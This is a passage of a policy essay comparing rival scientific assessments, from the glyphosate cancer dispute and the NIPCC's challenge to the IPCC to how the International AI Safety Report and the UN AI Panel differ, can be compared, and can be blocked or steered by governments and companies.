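Agri-Pulse's *Glyphosate unlikely to pose cancer risk through diet, WHO says* (2016) reports that campaigners against glyphosate rallied around IARC's finding, while Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, derided it and welcomed the FAO/WHO finding as "rigorous". This is forum shopping, in which people choose whichever body's finding suits them.

California's law on toxic chemicals, Proposition 65, uses IARC's findings as one trigger for listing a chemical, so the state listed glyphosate in 2017 without having to choose between assessments. Farm groups sued because businesses would then have to warn customers about cancer. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that requiring this warning violated sellers' freedom of speech. The judges objected to a warning about a risk "never confirmed by any regulatory body", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth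 Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights*.

For a while, some cancer patients won in court. John Durnell, who had used Roundup for about 20 years, persuaded a Missouri jury to award him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against claims like his (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The justices held that states can't require a warning that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has not required, but they did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer.

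In both American cases, the law settled which assessment counted. An AI law that takes effect when a named panel finds a danger would likely lead to the same fights over the panel's standing.

Bayer, which now owns Monsanto and denies that Roundup causes cancer, will still pay up to $7.25 billion over two decades after the Supreme Court's ruling. A Missouri judge approved the settlement in November 2026 (Lieb, 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*).

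New research has not ended the argument. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute in Italy reported several kinds of cancer in rats that had received glyphosate at doses the EU considers safe. According to Henderson's *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*, the European Chemicals Agency's risk committee decided in September 2026 that the study did not change its view, but said its official explanation would take a few months. In November, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released three analyses. Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) cited them to criticize the EPA. Three days later, Health Nerd's *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer* (2026) objected that they contained no new data and did not support much of a link.

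### A panel built to disagree

IARC and EFSA each had other work before they disagreed, whereas the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change (NIPCC) exists to dispute the IPCC. The physicist S. Fred Singer gathered its first members in 2003. The Heartland Institute, an American free-market think tank, began publishing its reports in 2008, starting with *Nature, Not Human Activity, Rules the Climate*. The NIPCC presents its work as an independent second opinion.

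Its funding is an obvious reason for suspicion. Budget papers leaked from Heartland in 2012 put the cost of the writing team at about $300,000 a year and described the foundations paying for it as wanting to remain anonymous. But funding alone is a poor test. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted the published temperature records, founded Berkeley Earth to check them. One of its early funders was a foundation of Charles Koch, whose companies refine oil. Muller's team published its data and code, and in 2011 found that land had warmed about as much as other scientists had reported. The next year Muller wrote that humans were almost entirely the cause.

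Muller's method could produce an answer that he and his funders didn't expect, which was harder for the NIPCC because it set out to collect evidence that the IPCC had supposedly ignored. Readers can learn from such a collection, but it isn't a judgement on all the evidence.

The two groups also handled challenges differently. Muller changed his mind in public. In 2013, after a Chinese translation of the NIPCC's work came out, Heartland announced that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had endorsed the work. The Academy called the claim completely false. In 2017 Heartland began mailing American science teachers a book by NIPCC authors, *Why Scientists Disagree About Global Warming*. A teacher with no training in climate science could easily have thought that the field was evenly divided.

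The IPCC has made real mistakes, and hostile readers have a strong motive to look for them. The most famous was its 2007 statement that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Glaciologists such as Graham Cogley in Canada did much to expose the error, without needing a rival panel.

By these tests, IARC and EFSA both resemble Muller much more than Singer. Each follows published rules that could lead to either answer, even if each accuses the other of applying them badly.

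### Are overlapping institutions a strength?

Political scientists have a more general version of this argument. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Robert Keohane and David Victor found that a loose set of treaties, clubs and agencies governs climate change, rather than a single system of rules. They called this a regime complex and thought it could work better than one comprehensive treaty, because countries that agree on one problem can act without waiting for agreement on the others, and can change one set of rules without reopening the rest. They also warned that a badly arranged complex can produce contradictory rules and give opponents more places to block progress.

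In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) use the history of other international bodies to weigh the case for a central institution. It would carry more political weight, could keep policies consistent, and would save governments the cost of sending delegates to many meetings. But it might take years to set up and be slow to adapt, and if it failed, there would be nothing to replace it. It would also have to choose between strict rules that few countries accept and weak rules that many accept.

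Cihon and colleagues thought forum shopping could help or hurt. Rich countries once moved negotiations on patents and copyright away from a UN trade body where poorer countries had more influence, and eventually into the talks that created the World Trade Organization. Weaker states and campaigners can also change forums, but powerful states usually do it more successfully. Cihon and colleagues concluded that an institution's design matters more than whether it is central, and that a bad central body could be worse than none. For now, they wanted someone to monitor whether existing efforts were becoming coordinated on their own.

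Both papers are about institutions that make or coordinate rules, and their arguments only partly apply to scientific assessments. The climate bodies that Keohane and Victor describe mostly relied on one assessor, the IPCC, so their case for many rule-makers is compatible with a single scientific reference and may even depend on it. Forum shopping is also much easier with assessments, because a minister who prefers another report only has to quote it, while moving a trade negotiation to another forum takes years of diplomacy.

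### Whether AI assessments can be compared

One report may find that the risks from AI are growing quickly while another finds that they are mostly stable. These findings contradict each other only if both reports cover the same systems and harms. The main AI bodies and the EU's AI Act differ in which systems and harms they cover.

| | Safety Report (2026) | UN Panel | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
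| Which AI | General-purpose systems, mainly the most advanced | Systems that "perceive, learn and act", outside the military | Machine-based systems that infer outputs from inputs |
| How it sorts risks | By cause: misuse, malfunction or mass adoption | By area of life, in seven domains | By how strictly the law treats each use |
| Where biased loan-scoring software belongs | Largely outside its scope | Human rights or economic effects | "High-risk" |

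An official worried about loan decisions could read the Safety Report and wrongly conclude that scientists see no problem. A bank lobbyist could encourage this mistake.

The distinction between hazard and risk also applies to AI. A laboratory test may show that a model can help a novice make a pathogen, which is a hazard. Estimating the risk means asking how many people would try, what else they would need and whether safeguards would stop them. If one panel assessed the hazard and another the risk, they could appear to disagree as much as the two WHO groups did.

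No government is widely known to have used the Safety Report and the UN Panel against each other, probably because the two have agreed on so much. But there are milder cases of choosing a convenient report. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that required large developers to publish their safety plans. The company cited an expert report that the state's governor had commissioned, which favoured "trust but verify", and contrasted the bill with an earlier one that had imposed more technical requirements. One of the report's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had signed the 2023 proposal for an AI panel alongside Anthropic's chief executive.

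Anthropic did nothing improper, since the report supported disclosure and the company did not have to hide a contrary finding. But a report that recommends policies is more useful to a company defending a position than one that doesn't. If more bodies assess AI, companies will have more such reports to choose from.

### What duplication costs

Experts' time is the scarcest resource. The UN Panel held more than 60 online meetings in about three months. If a typical one lasted 90 minutes and 15 members attended, the meetings took 1,350 hours. The three days in Madrid took up to 120 working days among 40 members. Together, these come to more than a year's full-time work for one person, before any writing. Much of that time would have been needed under any arrangement, because the Panel covers subjects that the Safety Report leaves out. Time is wasted only on subjects where both groups read the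 same papers and reach the same conclusion, and even there governments get some reassurance.

Raising money from donors is a more immediate problem for the Panel, which relies partly on donations, than for the Safety Report. Every new assessment that seeks donations will probably approach the same donors. A foundation might do more good by paying for outside reviewers for the second global report than by funding a third.

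Disagreements between assessments burden small governments. The Safety Report and the Panel's preliminary report total 278 pages, which an official could read in a day or two. Working out why they differ takes far longer, and a ministry with one AI specialist may never manage it. The ministry could ask a friendly government or a company for advice, but that would defeat the purpose of an independent assessment.

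A disagreement can also make the next assessment take more work. After the dispute with IARC, the EU's reassessment of the weedkiller glyphosate ran to about 11,000 pages, when a typical one has fewer than 5,000, according to EFSA's *Glyphosate* page. The consultations attracted 416 submissions and an unprecedented number of comments. The European Commission had to extend glyphosate's approval by a year because EFSA needed more time. Public interest in glyphosate would have been high anyway, so the dispute doesn't account for all of this.

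### Making a disagreement useful

EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency avoided some of these problems in that reassessment. The chemicals agency judged the hazard and EFSA judged the risk. Both started from the same draft by four countries, held their consultations at the same time, and used the same definitions and evidence, so nobody had to reconcile two incompatible reports. But this made their assessments less independent. EFSA based its work on the other agency's hazard opinion, so people who count the two agencies as separate votes against IARC are partly counting the same judgement twice.

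AI assessors could share less than this and still produce assessments that are easy to compare. They could agree on what to call each risk and keep a public list of studies that marks which ones each group used. A WHO task force did something similar when it compared the studies IARC had cited on glyphosate with those the FAO/WHO meeting had used in 2004. Acamedia's *Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues* reproduces the task force's objectives. Such a list shows whether one group overlooked a study, though it can't show why two groups weighed the same study differently.

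When assessments disagree, the groups that produced them have to explain why together. European law already requires this in some cases. If the European Food Safety Authority and another EU agency disagree on an important scientific point, they must either resolve the disagreement or publish a joint document setting out the dispute and the uncertainties in the data.

In 2023, two EU agencies disagreed about bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut the daily intake it considered safe by a factor of 20,000, largely because the chemical affected immune cells in mice. The two agencies published a paper explaining that the European Medicines Agency wanted proof that such changes lead to disease in animals or people, while EFSA thought a possible link was enough. An official could understand the dispute in a few minutes and decide how cautious to be.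 The European Commission took the more cautious view and in December 2024 banned the chemical from most materials that touch food.

The rule didn't cover IARC, which is not an EU body. EFSA's director said in early 2016 that the two agencies would meet to discuss their evidence and methods, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *EFSA Defends Conclusion to its Assessment of Glyphosate Safety*. Even so, the best accounts of their disagreement came in separate papers, each defending one side. Portier later testified for people suing Monsanto, and Tarazona and his colleagues were explaining their own agencies' work. A reader has to compare the two papers line by line to find, for example, that they count the five extra animal studies differently.

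EFSA has since become more open with its critics. In December 2025, EFSA and the chemicals agency questioned the Ramazzini Institute's scientists about their rat study, and EFSA (2026) published the questions and answers the following March. This time it was the institute that asked for some passages to be removed.

The Safety Report and the UN Panel could adopt the EU's rule without a treaty. Both should publish again before governments meet for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027. If their findings on biological weapons still differ in strength, they could publish a two-page note explaining whether one group had seen newer studies, counted a different kind of help as dangerous, or was more cautious. They should write it only after both reports are final, because a group that expects to explain a disagreement may be tempted to avoid one. Bengio leads both groups, so Maria Ressa and a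 Safety Report writer who does not sit on the Panel should probably draft the note.

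## Whether governments and companies can block or steer an assessment

Such a note would be worth little if a government or company could dictate its contents. Outsiders can most obviously do that by changing the text, but they can also influence who the experts are, what they cover, how much money they have and which data they see. Governments can also withdraw from the assessment.

| Point of pressure | Safety Report | UN Panel | IPCC |
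|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers but not writers | The Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the General Assembly votes | Governments elect the leaders and nominate many of the authors |
| Setting scope | The chair and writers | The members, except that states ruled out military AI | Governments agree the outline |
| Approving text | The chair decides | The members decide | Governments approve summaries line by line |
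| Paying | Britain and Mila supply the secretariat | UN resources and donations | Voluntary contributions, under a budget that governments must all accept |
| Supplying data | Companies choose what to share | Companies choose what to share | Mostly published research and official statistics |
| Withdrawing | A country stops nominating an adviser | A state can ignore the Panel but has no seat to give up | A country stops attending and paying |

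Governments have the most control over the science in the IPCC and the least in the Safety Report. But the Safety Report is the easiest for a single government to stop, because other countries have no obvious way to make Britain keep its promise to continue hosting the secretariat. A government would need the General Assembly's support to stop the UN Panel.

### The argument over states' links to the UN Panel

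When governments negotiated the terms of the UN Panel, developing countries wanted to keep what their negotiator, Tony Oweke, calls a "tenuous link" to it. Governments would have given guidance on how the Panel was run and had more say in nominating its experts. Oweke recalls in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Richer countries might describe the negotiations differently.

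Such a link could have kept the experts informed about what health and education ministries need to know. It could also have let a government complain about an awkward finding before the Panel published it.

The richer countries mostly got what they wanted, since the Panel's members control their own text. But governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the Panel's work, and Oweke says they settled for a vague resolution because it was politically expedient. So the members had to work out many of their own procedures. In February 2026 Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures.

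Governments also wanted to limit the UN's influence. Oweke describes UN agencies competing for donors' money and for control of AI policy, and sometimes lobbying governments for stronger mandates. So states refused to leave the secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and asked for support from a group of agencies. But the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat.

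### The vote on the members

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the AI panel. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

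The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than trying to "regulate or stifle" new technology. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes her saying that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes". She also complained that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way".

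Most of this is an objection to UN regulation, and the Panel can't regulate anything. But its reports go straight to the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss rules, so a government that wants the UN to stay out of AI has some reason to oppose the Panel too.

The complaint about selection bears more directly on the science. Guterres chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates after two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, and Gill's office had reviewed them. If Oweke is right that UN bodies compete for influence over AI, the reviewers had some stake in who was chosen. But the result does not look like a takeover by authoritarian states, since China has two members, the same number as the United States.

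Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained from the vote because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't reject him and accept the other 39. The same rule stops a government from voting down a single scientist whose work it dislikes.

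The Group of 77 (2026), the bloc that Oweke had represented, regretted that a vote was held at all. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the bloc, argued that impartial science would help developing countries gain "technological autonomy", seize opportunities and manage risks. She also called for affordable financing and technology transfer, which are political demands rather than scientific questions. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and systems) as a "core issue".

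In November the Panel published its second thematic brief, on capacity-building. The subject isn't evidence that China pressured anyone, because the members choose their own subjects and many countries need this kind of help. But an outsider couldn't tell whether the experts had given in to a request or thought it was a good idea.

### The American withdrawals

The 2025 edition of the Safety Report named the US Department of Commerce among its backers. American officials also commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but the United States declined to back the final version. Bengio confirmed this when the report came out. The department did not answer a journalist's request for comment, and the government does not appear to have explained the decision since. It may have disliked something in the text or been avoiding international commitments in general.

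The second explanation fits what the government was doing elsewhere. Four weeks before the report came out, President Trump signed *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), a memorandum that covers 66 organisations. They include the IPCC, its biodiversity counterpart IPBES, and the United Nations University, which handles administration for the UN Panel's editors. It is unclear whether the memorandum has affected the editors' work.

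But the United States did endorse the declaration from India's AI summit later that February. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets this as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI. The Safety Report is voluntary too, so opposition to binding rules can't fully explain why the United States stayed away from it.

A country cannot formally leave the IPCC, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part, but it can stop contributing. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the American withdrawal reports that the United States missed a full IPCC meeting for the first time in March 2025 and the next one that October, and paid nothing that year. NASA also ended the contract for the unit that supported authors writing about how to cut emissions.

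The United States had provided about 30% of all voluntary contributions in the IPCC's history, or roughly $67 million. Its absence leaves a gap of about $2 million in an annual budget of about $9 million, according to e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. The IPCC has been covering the gap from its reserves.

American scientists are still taking part, although their government has left. About 55 scientists at American institutions are writing the IPCC's next main reports, and universities and charities have helped pay for travel that the government would once have covered. Two Americans also sit on the UN Panel. The US government has given up its say over the wording of the IPCC's summaries, at least until it sends a delegation again.

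### How a few members delayed the IPCC

The countries that stayed in the IPCC have delayed its work more than the one that left. The next assessment has three main reports, on climate science, the effects of climate change and cutting emissions. Governments disagree about whether all three should be ready for the second "global stocktake", a review of the world's progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in late 2028.

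At an IPCC meeting in Istanbul in January 2024, most governments supported aiming for 2028, but a few "strenuously objected", Carbon Brief reported at the time. One person in the room said that most of the resistance came from Saudi Arabia, China and India. The IPCC decides by consensus, so the few objectors could prevent a decision. Governments also failed to agree at the next five meetings, most recently in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

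*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that delegates were still considering, which were not very far apart. Under all four, the report on climate science would come out in April or May 2028. The last of the three reports would come out in September 2028 on the fastest timetable and ten months later, in July 2029, on the slowest.

The objectors have serious reasons. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, less than three years later. India argued that a rushed schedule would make it harder for scientists from developing countries to take part. Saudi Arabia said that governments with few staff could not keep up with overlapping reviews, and that the timetable should not serve the political priorities of "a select group". But *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse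 over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that the least developed countries and small island states, which have as much reason as anyone to worry about a shortage of staff, had pushed for 2028.

Delay also favored the countries that wanted later reports. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision by the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting. In December governments put the decision off again, until a meeting in Singapore in March. If Skea was right, those countries will get at least some of what they wanted without having persuaded the others.

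The dispute then spread to the budget. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks explains that some countries objected to budget proposals because they thought the figures favoured a particular timetable. Without an agreed budget, the IPCC's secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has. On 4 December, less than a month before some of the work would have had to stop, governments approved a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise".

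More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and time differences would make it hard to join these online talks. A negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten of them managed to join. The IPCC's press release was more positive, but Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, co-chair of the group on climate science, as saying the work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

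Governments' power to block an assessment came more from the consensus rule than from having a single assessor. In the General Assembly, the United States objected to the UN Panel's members and was outvoted. If the Assembly had needed consensus, the Panel would have had no members that day. Morse and colleagues had a similar problem in mind when they proposed that a council of states could approve a UN report by a two-thirds majority. However, a government that is outvoted can truthfully say that it never agreed.

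Neither AI body needs governments to agree on a publication date, so no state can delay a report by withholding agreement. The Assembly could change this for the UN Panel when it reviews the Panel's terms.

### What companies can do without a vote

Governments disagreed about their own role in the UN Panel but largely agreed that it needed protection from large technology companies. Oweke doubts that they have protected it. He counts four members, a tenth of the Panel, whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

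His count is only a rough measure of industry's influence. It leaves out past ties. For example, Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) mentions that Wang Jian, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business. The count also doesn't distinguish between an employee who protects an employer and one who warns colleagues that a company's published tests are weaker than they look. The four can't force a finding on the other 36, and no company can have more than two people on the Panel. But in a group that wants broad agreement, a few determined people can often get a finding's wording softened.

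Donors are another possible channel of influence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the Panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article came out four days after the Panel's brief on OpenAI's agents. Such ties should be public, but they don't show that a donor changed a finding. The brief is mixed evidence of influence, because the Panel blamed the neglect of basic cybersecurity, but critics thought the brief was too easy on OpenAI.

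Withholding data is probably the most effective way for a company to block or steer an assessment. Climate scientists have some protection against missing data. After the US government stopped reporting its emissions to the UN, Robbie Andrew of CICERO, a Norwegian climate institute, told Carbon Brief that outside groups could "get pretty close" to the official carbon dioxide figures. They can estimate emissions from energy statistics, although farming, land use and other greenhouse gases are much harder to estimate. AI assessors have no comparable way to estimate a developer's unpublished test results. Companies made the vast majority of the important models of 2025, so universities can't simply repeat the tests on models of their own.

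A company's refusal is also harder to see than a government's. The United States' vote in February is public knowledge, but when an assessment contains no evidence of some danger, readers usually can't tell whether nobody looked, somebody looked and found nothing, or a company found something and kept it private. The UN Panel and the Safety Report's team could each publish a list of what they asked every developer for and what they received. This would take little effort, and developers who cooperated would have no reason to object.

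### Are several venues harder to block?

The main argument for having several assessments is that they have different weak points. Britain could close the Safety Report's secretariat, and a majority of the General Assembly could end the UN Panel, but neither has the power to do both. States barred the Panel from assessing military AI, but their resolution doesn't stop anyone else from doing so.

The events of early 2026 support this argument less than they first appear to. Within ten days, the United States declined to back one report and voted against the other body's members. Both efforts continued because neither needed American consent. A single body with the same rules would have continued too, and even the IPCC is still working without its largest donor. A second body would prove useful only if the first one closed.

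The argument against having several assessments is that it makes leaving one easier. A government that leaves the only assessment lets other countries shape the text that everyone will negotiate from. If there are two, it can leave the one it dislikes, support the other and still claim to respect the science.

So far, the United States has not behaved like this. It withdrew from the IPCC even though the IPCC has no official rival, and it backed neither of the AI bodies. A government that is content to have no international assessment will not stay in one just because it lacks an alternative. The argument applies better to governments that want to be seen to follow the evidence, and there are probably many more of those.

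A hostile government's departure is also not always bad for an assessment. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, expected UN climate negotiations to go better without a Trump delegation because he thought it would only obstruct them. He added that a long American absence could give other reluctant countries an excuse to do nothing. An assessment that governments must approve would face the same trade-off. The two AI reports would benefit less from a hostile government leaving, because they don't need government approval and so are harder to obstruct, but they could lose nearly as much recognition.

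Worse, each bloc could set up its own scientific assessment. China is building support for a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Lovelace told the General Assembly that the United States would work with "like-minded nations" on AI that reflected their shared values. Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models. If each side appointed its own panel to judge whether such models are too dangerous to release, American officials would dismiss a Chinese finding that they are not, and Chinese officials would suspect the American panel of protecting American companies if it found that they are.

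Neither side has yet shown any sign of planning such a panel. China voted for the UN Panel, has two scientists on it and nominated an adviser to the 2026 Safety Report. Both reports also have American contributors, regardless of their government's position. This mix makes it hard for one bloc to dismiss either report as the other's propaganda, and a new assessment with members from only one side would lack that advantage.

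Having several assessments protects least against companies. A developer can give its data to the friendliest assessor and claim to have cooperated, which it could not do with a single panel. The European Commission can demand documents, but this would help the UN Panel and the Safety Report's team only if the Commission were able and willing to share them.
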